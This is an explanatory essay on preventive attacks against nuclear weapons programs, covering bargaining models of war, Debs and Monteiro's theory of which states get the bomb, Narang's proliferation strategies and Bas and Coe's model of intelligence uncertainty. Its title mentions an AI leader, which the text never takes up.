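# Windows of vulnerability: when states building nuclear weapons escape preventive attack, and whether an AI leader could stop them all

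## Why a state would attack a nuclear program, and when it would not

Nuclear weapons take years to build, and a state cannot use them to protect itself until they are finished. Rivals that fear the finished weapons may decide to destroy the program first. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea also had enemies with the means to strike, but all four built working weapons.

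The window of vulnerability is the period between the start of a nuclear program and a usable weapon, when force can still stop the program. (The phrase also referred to an American debate of the late 1970s about whether Soviet missiles could destroy American land-based missiles on the ground.) A state inside the window is called a proliferator, which means it has no nuclear weapons but is trying to build them, or other states credibly suspect that it is.

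### What a program consists of

A state building nuclear weapons has to make fissile material, design a weapon around it, and find a way to deliver the weapon. Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and it is usually the hardest part to make and hide.

In natural uranium only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. Uranium at 20% is closer to weapons grade than these percentages suggest, because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. For each atom of uranium-235 there are about 139 others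 in natural uranium, 19 at 5% and only four at 20%. The time needed to enrich the uranium the rest of the way depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and on the size and enrichment of the stock fed into them. A state with a large stock of partly enriched uranium can therefore be close to having enough material for a bomb without constructing any new buildings.

The other route is plutonium, which the state produces by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separates chemically in a second plant. A reactor is hard to conceal for long because it is a large fixed structure that gives off heat. A centrifuge plant can be smaller and can be built underground.

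Weapon design leaves fewer traces, because engineers can do much of the work on an implosion bomb in ordinary laboratories and workshops. Such a bomb uses a shell of conventional explosive to squeeze a fissile core until a chain reaction can run. Iran's work on a warhead has long been disputed. According to the Miami Herald, American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, hold that Iran stopped developing one in 2003, while Israel and some experts contend that it secretly kept key parts of the effort. Missile flight tests are easy to see, but they prove little about a bomb on their own, because many states own missiles and aircraft for other reasons.

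An attacker will usually aim at the plants that make fissile material, since they are large, slow to replace and essential to building a weapon. Such an attack works best early, because destroying a plant does not eliminate the material it has already made, which fits into a modest number of containers.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

An attack on an unfinished nuclear program is almost always preventive, meaning that the attacker uses force now to avoid a worse balance of power later, even though the target is not about to attack. An attack is pre-emptive when the attacker believes that its enemy is about to strike. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation monograph, distinguishes the two by motive. A preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, while a pre-emptive attacker wants to strike before its enemy does.

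The usual example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria to head off an assault it expected from its neighbors. *Striking First* describes it as arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Even here the motives may have been mixed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, argue that fear of Israel's nuclear program helped cause the war, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial. Preventive motives are much more common. German leaders in 1914 expected industrial growth to make Russia too strong to defeat within a few years, and they preferred to fight before that happened. They overestimated Russian growth, and preventive attack always carries the risk of such errors because it relies on a forecast.

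States generally accept a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defense, whereas a preventive attack is usually illegal and so does the attacker more political damage. Governments therefore have a reason to call preventive attacks pre-emptive. The United States and Britain described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emption, although Iraq was not poised to attack anyone.

Nuclear programs blur the line between preventive and pre-emptive attack because a state may feel it must act soon against a distant danger. When Israel considered attacking the Iraqi reactor in 1981, the danger was years away, but Israeli leaders believed their chance to remove it was about to pass. Some legal scholars have proposed allowing force in that situation, but the proposal had not won wide acceptance when RAND published its study.

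### Why the two sides do not simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there should always be a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20. If their chances of winning are even, each expects $30 from a war, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. An explanation of war therefore has to show why states sometimes fail to find such a division or to keep to it.

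One of Fearon's answers is that states hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. The other is the commitment problem, which applies especially to nuclear programs. A state that is about to become stronger cannot commit itself not to use its new strength. It may promise, even sincerely, to be content with its present share, but no court or police force can make it keep that promise.

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). Suppose a proliferator and its rival divide something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The proliferator has a 30% chance of winning a war today and would have a 60% chance once it had the bomb. War today is therefore worth 56 a year to the rival (70% of the remaining 80) and 24 to the proliferator. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 for the rival and 35 for the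 proliferator. But once the proliferator has the bomb, war would be worth 48 a year to it, so it would no longer accept 35. The rival would have to concede at least 48, leaving itself at most 52. Fighting now is worth 56 to the rival, so it attacks, even though both sides can see a deal that would be better than war. The proliferator could give the rival everything until it gets the bomb, but that would not make up the difference if the wait is short and both sides care about the long run.

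For patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the proliferator's chance of victory and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.20. If war destroyed a quarter of the stake instead of a fifth, preventing the same bomb would no longer be worth a war. If it destroyed half or more, no shift in power could be large enough to make war worthwhile, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

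Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emption. A state that waits gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning, and being struck first subtracts f, no peaceful division is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d.

In this account, preventive war can happen even if nobody is mad, greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not expect a later attack. It fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. In earlier models, power always shifts toward the same side. Bas and Coe instead allow new weapons to reach either side at uncertain times, and they find that the fear of a later war then becomes a reason for war now. They also find that preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Because states act on forecasts,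 they may attack a program that would have failed anyway, or leave alone one that is about to succeed.

Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avert an attack. This option is more open to proliferators than to most rising powers, because closing an enrichment plant is far more feasible than dismantling an economy. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, build on the fact that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. War becomes possible when the rival cannot observe it, a problem that separate models address.

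Other theorists doubt that large shifts in power are this dangerous. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which combines a model with tests on power shifts and wars between states, argues that earlier models predict too many wars because they ignore how states keep revising uncertain estimates of the balance of power. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, a declining state that adopts limited containment can learn whether the rising state's aims are benign. If they are, it has no need to fight, even when the shift is large. This does not help a proliferator whose rival already believes its aims are hostile, and such proliferators are the ones whose programs rivals most want to stop.

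Still, attacks have been few. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts arguably three until then that singled out nuclear facilities, excluding strikes during wider wars in the Persian Gulf. These were the sabotage and bombing of a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43, and the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. States considered such attacks much more often than they carried them out. The commitment problem gives a state a motive to attack, but the state also has to weigh what it could lose by attacking.

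### A rule for when a rival attacks

The following rule puts the motive and the price together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for a real case. A rival attacks when

p × s × L > C

Here p is the rival's confidence that the program is real, s is the chance that a strike works, and L is the loss the rival would suffer if the proliferator built the bomb. L includes both the chance that the weapon is ever used and the worse bargains the rival would have to accept for as long as the weapon existed. C is the total harm the rival expects to suffer if it attacks: its own losses, retaliation, the risk of a wider war, and political and economic damage. Political damage alone can be enough to deter an attack. *Striking First* cites Israel's decision not to strike Egypt pre-emptively in October 1973 as a case where political damage outweighed a considerable military advantage.

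Suppose that L is 100, s is 0.6 and C is 80. The rival attacks only if p is greater than 80 ÷ (0.6 × 100), which is 1.33. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the rival does not attack even when it knows of the program for certain. With these values of L and s, a strike is worth at most 60 to the rival, so any cost above 60 prevents an attack.

A proliferator can deter attack through its own capacity to retaliate or through a protector, a powerful state whose support makes an attack riskier. In the theory of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, a proliferator needs both the "willingness" to pay for a bomb and the "opportunity" to build one, which it has when its adversaries cannot credibly threaten to stop it by force.

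The rule assumes that a successful strike ends the program, but real strikes more often delay it. If the loss of 100 is spread evenly over twenty years, a strike that delays the program by three years saves the rival 15. According to *Striking First*, removing a state's nuclear threat for good will generally require replacing the regime that chose to build the weapons, which is far more expensive than an air raid. A strike can also make matters worse. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that an attack may persuade a state with only a rudimentary program to give it up, but may speed up the program of a state that has already mastered the production of fissile material. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are hardly enough cases to confirm it.

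If one strike buys only time, the attacker can strike again. Bas and Coe mention this option but set it aside. They note that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated, so the attacker's choice depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of the two. Under the rule, each round brings a new C, and s may fall as the target learns what to bury and disperse. But each delay also allows time for a change of government or of mind. The two rounds of strikes on Iran do not yet show which effect is stronger. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how they affected Iran's ability to produce nuclear weapons.

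The rule also leaves out bargaining. It compares attacking with doing nothing, and a strike that beats doing nothing may still be worse than a deal. The inequality does affect what kind of deal is possible. When p × s × L is well above C, the proliferator has good reason to trade away its program to avoid an attack. When it is below C, the threat to attack is not credible, and the rival has to offer something in return for restraint. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that engagement has the better record, and her example is the Agreed Framework, signed in 1994, under which North Korea froze its production of plutonium. The agreement broke down in late 2002 and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so a deal, like a strike, may only delay a program.

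## Why weak states without a protector have not built the bomb

Many states with strong reasons to want nuclear weapons have never built them. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had enemies in Iran, Israel and the United States. West Germany stood on the front line of the Cold War until 1989, and Taiwan still faces a much stronger China. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) explains such cases by separating the wish for the bomb from the chance to build it. A weak state stands to gain more from the bomb than a strong one, but its enemies would also lose less by attacking its program.

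Debs and Monteiro's theory involves the proliferator, its adversaries and any allies it has. The adversaries would lose relative power if the proliferator got the bomb. The allies might lose influence over it or be dragged into its wars. Debs and Monteiro complain that earlier scholars mostly studied one side at a time, asking either why a state wants the bomb or how other states keep it from getting one. They think the outcome depends on how these interests interact, and they explain it by the threat the proliferator faces, its conventional (non-nuclear) strength relative to its adversaries, and how far it can rely on an ally.

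### Wanting the bomb and being able to build it

A state is willing to build the bomb when it expects to gain more security than the program costs. Without a serious threat, it has little to gain. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014), which first set out this theory, uses Brazil as its main example. It dates the Brazilian program from 1953, when officials made a secret deal for three gas centrifuges. The deal fell through, but by the 1980s Brazil had learned to enrich uranium itself. In 1984 its air force proposed setting off a nuclear explosion the following March, just before the military handed power to a civilian president. President Figueiredo refused because he feared the reaction abroad and saw no benefit to Brazil's security. Maximiano da Fonseca, who was navy minister until that year, thought a Brazilian bomb would be "stupid" because "[w]e have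 no threats."

Among states that face a serious threat, weak ones have the most to gain from a bomb, because a state with a strong army can already deter or defeat most enemies.

A state's opportunity to build the bomb depends on its adversaries. The attack rule from the previous section applies here to a rival that is certain the program exists and that a strike would work. If the bomb would harm that rival more than carrying out an attack would, its threat to attack is credible even if unspoken. The proliferator may give up, or continue in secret and risk a strike. Debs and Monteiro think this helps explain why more than a dozen states started programs with a military side and never finished a weapon.

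This leaves a state without allies little room to build the bomb, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let m be the state's conventional strength, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the bomb is worth 100 × (1 − m) to the state and that the program costs 30. Suppose also that the adversary would lose 10 + 80m by launching a preventive attack and 50 if the state got the bomb. The state wants to build the bomb when 100(1 − m) > 30, which requires m to be below 0.7. It is safe from attack when 10 + 80m > 50, which requires m to be above 0.5. So only a state with a strength between 0.5 and 0.7 builds the bomb. The bomb is worth 80 to a state at 0.2, but the adversary would lose only 26 by attacking it. A state at 0.8 would be safe from attack, but the bomb is worth only 20 to it, less than the program costs.

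If the threat were twice as serious, so that the bomb was worth 200 × (1 − m), states with a strength of up to 0.85 would be willing to build it. This fits the claim that strong states seek the bomb only under the direst threats. The example probably overstates the chances of weak states, because it sets the adversary's loss at 50 regardless of which state gets the bomb. In reality, a bomb changes more when a weak state gets it, which gives the adversary a stronger reason to attack.

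### What an ally changes

An ally can give a state the security it might otherwise seek from a bomb. Japan, for example, relied on American guarantees against the Soviet Union and later against China. But an ally also makes its client more dangerous to attack, so a protected state has less reason to want the bomb but a better chance of getting one if it tries.

Suppose the weak state at 0.2 acquires an ally that removes a quarter of the threat and adds 30 to the cost of an attack. The bomb is now worth 60 to the state (75 × 0.8), which is still twice what the program costs. An attack would cost the adversary 56, which is more than the 50 it would save. The ally lets the state build the bomb but does not make it feel safe enough to do without one. Had the ally removed three-quarters of the threat, the bomb would have been worth only 20, and the state would have had no reason to build it.

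A client state may doubt that its ally will defend its territory in future, or it may have aims the ally does not share. Pakistan in the 1980s doubted that American protection would last. France had the protection of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) but wanted to pursue broader goals independently of the United States.

The ally can also use what Debs and Monteiro call "sticks" and "carrots" to influence its client. Sticks include inspections, limits on nuclear supplies and sanctions, all backed by the threat to withdraw protection. Carrots include public pledges, troops, weapons sales and the stationing of nuclear weapons on the client's soil. They argue that sticks work only on weak clients. In the example, if the ally leaves the weak state at 0.2, the cost of attacking it falls from 56 back to 26, and it loses its chance to build the bomb. A client at 0.6 has much less to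 fear from losing its ally, because attacking it would still cost the adversary 58. The ally has to win over this client with carrots, but a smaller reduction in the threat is enough. The client at 0.6 no longer gains from building the bomb once the ally removes a quarter of the threat, while the client at 0.2 would need at least 62.5% of it removed.

Taiwan fits this account well. American support weakened in the 1970s as the United States drew closer to China, and Taiwan wanted a bomb. But it was too weak to risk losing the support that remained, so the United States was able to make it stop. South Korea considered a bomb after President Nixon reduced American commitments in Asia, and Debs and Monteiro credit renewed American guarantees with changing its mind. That case is less clear than they suggest, because the United States also pressed South Korea in 1975 and 1976 to cancel its purchase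 of a French plant for separating plutonium. The guarantees and the pressure came together, so it is hard to tell which changed South Korea's mind.

An ally may also decide not to use its leverage. The prospect of a West German bomb alarmed the Soviet Union and several NATO members. The United States feared that it could break up the alliance or drag America into a war, so Washington put heavy pressure on West Germany. The Soviet Union reacted much less strongly to the French program, and the United States tolerated it.

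Other research on alliances gives mixed results. Debs and Monteiro cite Dan Reiter, who found that American troops stationed in a client state had no effect on its nuclear status, and Alexander Lanoszka, who concluded that fear of losing those troops was crucial to the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. Their own theory could reconcile these findings. If an alliance makes some clients feel safe and gives others cover to build, its average effect across many countries could be close to zero even though it strongly affects each one.

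Cutting off supplies is unlikely to be enough without some threat behind it. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will pay more for centrifuges, look for another seller or make them itself, as several of today's nuclear powers did.

### How the authors classified the cases

The theory is only as reliable as the judgments about which states were strong and which had a protector. In the appendix to their article, Monteiro and Debs define an adversary as a country that the proliferator saw as an independent, direct threat that could justify nuclear weapons. To identify allies, they first use the International Crisis Behavior project, a scholarly database of crises between states. They find the latest crisis that set the proliferator against an adversary and involved a nuclear power as a full participant, and they record whose side the nuclear power took. If there is no such crisis,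 they check whether either superpower was involved in a lesser way, whether it had a defense treaty with one side, and which side welcomed its involvement. If there were no relevant crises at all, they rely on defense treaties in force when the program ended. If there were no such treaties either, they consider whether a superpower and the state in question had expected and prepared for the superpower's help.

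Egypt had a nuclear program with possible military uses from 1955 to 1967, and its adversary was Israel. In the crisis over the Six-Day War, the Soviet Union sided with Egypt and the United States with Israel. Neither superpower had a defense treaty with its partner, so both relationships count as informal alliances. Egypt therefore faced a serious threat and had a nuclear-armed protector, which satisfied much of the theory, but it did not build a bomb. The war damaged its economy so badly that the program became too expensive, and its atomic energy authority canceled all its capital projects.

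Fixed rules make it harder to bend a case to suit the theory, but they can produce strange results. The appendix lists the Soviet Union as China's ally in 1972 because the two had signed a defense treaty in 1950, even though their troops had fought on the border in 1969.

Debs and Monteiro add detailed histories of sixteen countries in the book. They find that every state that acquired the bomb believed it faced a grave threat, whatever its leaders felt about prestige. Among states without a great-power protector, only those that were strong relative to their adversaries succeeded. Among states with a protector, those that succeeded all had some security goal that the protector did not reliably cover. They also note that only Pakistan and North Korea have joined the nuclear powers since the Cold War ended in 1989 (Pakistan probably had a weapon slightly earlier, but did not test one until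 1998). They attribute the slowdown to American military dominance, which reassures allies and makes it easier to attack adversaries.

### Narang's strategies

The political scientist Vipin Narang studies how states pursue nuclear weapons rather than why. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) argues that they choose among hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His book *Seeking the Bomb* (Narang, 2022) develops this argument and attributes many of the choices to fear of preventive attack.

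A hedger develops the technical ability to make a bomb but puts off deciding whether to make one. A sprinter races openly for a weapon because nobody is in a position to stop it. A state in sheltered pursuit builds its bomb while a major power that could stop it, or let others stop it, chooses to do neither. A hider tries to finish its bomb before anyone finds out.

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book, sets out the questions Narang uses to predict which strategy a state will adopt. A state without an acute security threat will hedge, developing useful technology for some distant future. A state with an acute threat and a formal guarantee from a great power will also hedge, but as insurance in case the guarantee fails. If it has no guarantee, its strategy depends first on whether its political leaders agree that they want a bomb. Leaders in Sweden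 and Switzerland did not agree, so those states stopped short. If the leaders do agree, the state sprints if it can withstand military and economic pressure. If it can't, it looks for a major power to shelter it, and hides if none will.

By Narang's count, at least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 of them tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded, according to MIT News. The six sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India) all succeeded. According to Switzer's 2024 review, *Seeking The Bomb*, the three states that pursued the bomb under shelter (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) also got it, but of the ten that tried to hide, only South Africa did.

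These success rates partly reflect how Narang drew the categories. Sprinters are by definition the states that others could not stop. Shelter is easiest to recognize when it lasts until the bomb is ready, and a state that lost its shelter halfway might be counted as a hider. The hiders are also a mixed group. Switzer's account of them includes Taiwan and South Korea, which were hiding from their own protector at least as much as from their enemies. Their failure shows how much power a protector has over its client, but little about the danger of being bombed.

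Narang's model correctly predicts the strategy in more than 85% of historical cases, but Switzer regards it as a rule of thumb and not a testable statistical model. He points out that Narang starts with states that already want the bomb, usually because of hostile neighbors, and then asks whether they face a threat. He also thinks Narang puts too much weight on formal treaties, because what matters is whether the state believes its protector will keep its promise. Debs and Monteiro avoid part of this criticism because they distinguish between having an ally and being able to rely on it.

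### Has a weak, unprotected state ever succeeded?

Debs and Monteiro claim that no weak state without a protector has built the bomb. In its most precise form, their claim covers relatively weak states without a nuclear ally "committed to retaliating" for a preventive strike. This is a demanding definition of a protector, and probably not every state they count as protected had such an ally. Narang's idea of shelter is looser, since a major power can provide it just by choosing to ignore the weapons program.

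Israel's case is consistent with the claim but does little to confirm it, because Israel was both strong relative to its neighbors and partly protected, and there is no way to tell which of these it needed to escape attack. It built its weapons in the 1960s among hostile neighbors, using a reactor at Dimona that France had helped it construct. It was willing to do so because it could not get a firm American guarantee. According to Monteiro and Debs, President Nasser of Egypt learned in 1959 that Israel was pursuing the bomb and declared that an Israeli weapon could trigger a war. Israel had defeated Egyptian forces in 1956 and did so again in 1967, so an attack on its program would have risked heavy losses even if the United States had stayed out.

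Debs and Monteiro cite Israel as a case where American threats of abandonment failed, while MIT News, reporting Narang's view, describes tacit American support. Both can be right, because the United States pressed Israel over Dimona in the early 1960s and had largely accepted the program by the end of the decade. Debs and Monteiro would expect the early pressure to fail with a client that could defend itself.

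South Africa fits the claim less easily. Its leaders felt threatened after 1974, when pro-Soviet governments began to take power in Angola and Mozambique, and they could not count on the United States after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. They had a weapon by 1979. Debs and Monteiro discuss South Africa among the states with loose allies, but by their own account its ally was drifting away just as it finished the bomb. Without a reliable ally, South Africa fits the claim only if it was strong. It was strong compared with Angola and Mozambique, but weak compared with the Soviet Union, the hostile power behind them.

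The better explanation may be that no state had both the means to attack South Africa and enough reason to do it. Its neighbors lacked the means. The Soviet Union had little to fear from a handful of South African bombs, and it would have had to strike a distant country that the United States might still have defended. Under the attack rule, the rival's loss was too small to justify even a modest sacrifice. The theory allows for this, since it compares what an attacker would sacrifice with the consequences of a bomb. But the short version (a state must be strong or have a protector) leaves out the possibility that a weak state is safe because the only powers able to strike it have too little reason to.

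The states that come closest to being weak and unprotected are Iraq, Syria, Libya and Iran, and none of them has built a bomb. If each had had an even chance of success regardless of protection, the chance of all four failing would have been about 6%, so their record looks like fairly good evidence for the theory. But these governments may also have been bad at running nuclear programs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that poor management explains why programs since 1970 have taken so long. If each state had only one chance in five of building a bomb, the chance of all four failing would have been 41%, even without interference from their enemies.

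Debs and Monteiro answer that bad management slows a program but cannot explain why an adversary attacks it or why a state gives it up. Delay also lengthens the period in which an attack is possible. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the causes harder to separate. If an adversary bombs a slow program in its tenth year, the program failed because of both the bombing and the delay.

### Has secrecy ever been enough?

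A state that could hide its program completely would need neither strength nor a protector. Debs and Monteiro accept this in principle, saying in a footnote that a state facing a credible threat of attack could get the bomb only by presenting it as a fait accompli. They add that this has never happened and that modern surveillance and inspections make it highly improbable.

South Africa is the obvious test because it kept its weapons secret from most of the world until 1993, when it announced that it had built and dismantled them. Narang calls it "every hider's inspiration". He thinks it succeeded partly because American intelligence did not watch the Southern Hemisphere closely, and partly because the country was skilled at disguising how much uranium it could enrich.

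South Africa's program was never completely secret, however. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and told the United States, and South Africa called off the test under diplomatic pressure. In 1981 its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders that the country's nuclear capacities were growing. Both superpowers opposed a South African bomb and suspected that one was on the way, but neither credibly threatened to attack. Secrecy probably reduced the pressure on South Africa and left other governments unsure how far the program had got. But because South Africa faced no credible threat of attack, its case is consistent with the claim that no state has escaped such a threat by secrecy alone.

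The evidence for this claim is weak, however. Failed attempts at secrecy usually become public, while successful ones may stay unknown for years. A list of nuclear powers compiled in 1990 from tests and official statements would have left out South Africa, which had possessed a weapon for more than a decade. The record is also consistent with secrecy being difficult but not impossible. If a hidden program has a one in ten chance of reaching a bomb before discovery, several failures in a row are the most likely result.

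### Objections to the theory

A critic could say that Debs and Monteiro judge which states were strong already knowing which ones got the bomb. Strength here means the ability to inflict heavy losses in response to a preventive attack. If the main evidence for that ability is that nobody attacked, the argument is circular. North Korea shows this danger and is poor evidence for the theory, because any of several readings of its case would fit. In an early table of contents for their book, Debs and Monteiro grouped it with the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran under security threats. In the 2016 text they moved it to the chapter on loose allies, although they still explain its success by the damage it could do to South Korea with conventional weapons, independently of China. Narang, by contrast, told MIT News that North Korea could not have got the bomb without Chinese shelter.

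The case histories partly solve this problem. If the records show that an adversary's leaders considered a strike and rejected it because of its likely consequences, that evidence predates the outcome and so avoids the circularity. It is available only where governments have opened their archives or officials have talked. Where records are thin, hindsight can still affect the judgment of who was strong. The rules for identifying allies also often look at the end of a program, and the program's success or failure determines when that is. This matters because an ally's support can change a good deal over ten or twenty years.

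Many scholars reject the idea that outsiders can stop a determined state from building the bomb. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that no country had done so in half a century, and Shaw calls this the key finding of a generation of research. The disagreement is partly about the word "determined", because a government that gives up for fear of an attack will look afterward as if it had never been determined. Debs and Monteiro argue that military threats succeed mostly through such quiet retreats, and they name Iraq and Libya as states that credible threats helped to stop. Their argument is plausible, but an unspoken threat leaves little evidence, and a state may have given up for some other reason.

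Other critics doubt that security is the main motive. Scott Sagan's 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* offered domestic politics and international norms as explanations alongside security. He attributed India's 1974 test largely to the government's need for popularity, and the French bomb to a desire for great-power status. Debs and Monteiro reply that Sagan himself thought the security model explained most cases. Brazil stopped even though it wanted prestige and had much of the technology, which supports their reply. But Figueiredo also feared the reaction abroad, so Brazil's decision can't be attributed to the absence of a threat alone.

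They also criticize Etel Solingen's theory that governments committed to trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, while inward-looking governments tend to seek them. They object that it cannot explain why some inward-looking governments, such as those of China and North Korea, got the bomb while those of Egypt, Iraq and Libya did not. Maria Rublee stresses the growth of a norm against nuclear weapons, but they reply that six of today's nine nuclear powers had the bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so the norm cannot explain why those six built it and others did not.

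These replies are strongest at explaining which states get the bomb. Domestic politics may still decide whether a state that has a chance to build one takes it. The clearest disagreement is over Sweden. Debs and Monteiro say that Sweden gave up on the bomb because tensions in Europe eased and it came to expect American help against a Soviet attack. Narang, in Switzer's summary, attributes the decision to Swedish doubts about whether a bomb would deter an attack or make the country less safe. The two explanations overlap, because Swedes who expected American help had less reason to decide in favor of a bomb.

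Individual leaders, both those who seek the bomb and those who might attack to stop it, further complicate the explanation. Hymans argues that leaders who combine national pride with fear of a particular enemy are the most likely to seek the bomb. Debs and Monteiro answer that such fears must partly reflect the enemies a country really has, and that its security environment explains more than its leaders' psychology. Rachel Whitlark, in her 2021 book *All Options on the Table*, looks instead at the leaders who might order an attack. She finds that they come to office with settled beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred, and that these beliefs affect whether they consider force. John F. Kennedy, for example, was more interested in striking China's program than Lyndon Johnson was. Debs and Monteiro's answer to Hymans is less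 convincing against this finding, because the two presidents faced much the same enemy and program within a few years of each other. If Whitlark is right, an election in another country can change a proliferator's opportunity even when armies and alliances stay the same.

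## How uncertainty about a program leads to surprise, crisis or mistaken war

A government considering an attack seldom knows how advanced the other side's program is. The attack rule in the first section used a single number, p, for the rival's confidence that the program is real. In practice this confidence rises and falls as intelligence arrives or fails to arrive, and even the proliferator's own engineers can't be sure when the next step will work. In two models of this uncertainty, a rival sometimes attacks a state that was far from having a bomb, but the models differ on whether better intelligence makes war less likely.

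### Waiting until the bomb seems close

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a proliferator and a rival that bargain repeatedly over something both want. In each period the rival proposes a division, and the proliferator accepts it or goes to war. Meanwhile the proliferator works on a bomb in two stages. Each period of work in the first stage has some chance of moving the program to the second, where each period has some chance of producing a weapon. When they apply the model to real programs, Bas and Coe place a state in the first stage if it has not yet finished the reactor it needs for fissile material.

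The rival's intelligence services learn which stage the program has reached in some periods and learn nothing in others. If the proliferator gets the bomb, the rival finds out at once, but by then it has to offer better terms.

Bas and Coe focus on the case without a deal, where the rival neither rewards the proliferator for stopping nor punishes it just for working on the bomb. The proliferator then always continues, because success would improve every later bargain it makes. The rival tolerates a first-stage program, since the bomb is probably some way off and attacking now would give up years of peace. It attacks as soon as it learns that the program is in the second stage, provided that the bomb would reduce its chance of winning a war by enough. For patient states, that reduction must exceed the combined cost of the war to both sides, measured as a share of what they are dividing. In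 one of the simulations, the rival's chance of winning would fall by 35 percentage points, from 90% to 55%, while war would cost the two sides 6% between them, so the condition is easily met.

When no news arrives, the rival has to estimate which stage the program has reached. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first-stage program has a 20% chance per period of reaching the second stage, and a second-stage program has a 30% chance per period of producing a bomb. If the rival starts out knowing that the program is in the first stage, it should put the chance of the second stage at 15% after one silent period, 25% after two and 32% after three. This estimate never passes 58%, however long the silence lasts, because a program that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. If ε is the chance of leaving the first stage and λ the chance of finishing the second,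 the ceiling is ε(1 − λ) ÷ [λ(1 − ε)] when ε is smaller than λ. Otherwise the estimate rises toward 100%.

Bas and Coe show that the rival's best policy is to wait for a certain number of periods without news of the program and then attack on suspicion alone. News that the program is still in the first stage resets the count to zero.

Surprise acquisition happens when a program completes both stages before the rival learns of its progress or loses patience. North Korea may be an example. Bas and Coe read American intelligence as never judging that the program that North Korea restarted after 1994 was close to success, because by 2001 analysts thought the country had already obtained weapons in the mid-1990s.

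A crisis develops when a rival has gone so long without new intelligence about the program that it is close to attacking. New intelligence can then either lead the rival to start a war or calm it down. Bas and Coe report that from 2003 until early 2005 the United States and Israel apparently thought Iran was within four years of a bomb, and that new developments then led the United States to push the date back to 2010 at the earliest. A rival can go through several such crises over the same program.

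A mistaken war occurs when the rival stops waiting and attacks a program that is still in the first stage. If we add to the example a 40% chance per period that the rival learns the stage, and assume that it attacks after three silent periods, the proliferator gets the bomb 33% of the time. In another 31% of cases, the rival detects a second-stage program and attacks it. In the remaining 36%, it attacks on suspicion, and about two-thirds of these attacks are mistaken. If the rival waited six periods instead, mistaken wars would fall from 24% of cases to 3%, but the proliferator would get the bomb 49% of the time.

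Some of the model's assumptions favor the rival. The rival's intelligence may be missing but is never false, and an attack ends the contest permanently. The rival also always knows whether the proliferator has the bomb, although American analysts were unsure for years whether North Korea had it.

### Cheaper attacks, slower programs and better intelligence

If attacking has much smaller downsides for the rival, it waits less time before attacking on suspicion. Fewer proliferators get the bomb, but war becomes more likely, and so does mistaken war. In the example, this happens when the rival cuts its wait from six periods to three. A small reduction in the downsides may change nothing, because governments reconsider whether to attack only from time to time and the best moment may stay the same. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*,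 a summary of the paper, adds that better strike capabilities might deter states from seeking the bomb at all. This is plausible, but it can't happen in the no-deal version of the model, where the proliferator always keeps working.

Slowing a program down can make the proliferator more likely to get the bomb. Suppose sabotage or export controls halve the chance of leaving the first stage, from 20% to 10% per period. If the rival still attacks after three silent periods, the proliferator's chance of getting the bomb falls from 33% to 23%. But the rival now has less reason to hurry, and if it waits five periods instead, the chance rises to 40%. Bas and Coe's simulations suggest that large changes generally work this way, because the rival's response outweighs the direct effect of the delay. A proliferator that finds the work much easier may therefore be less likely to succeed, since its rival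 attacks sooner. Even when delay makes the bomb more likely, it still has some value to the rival because the bomb tends to arrive later.

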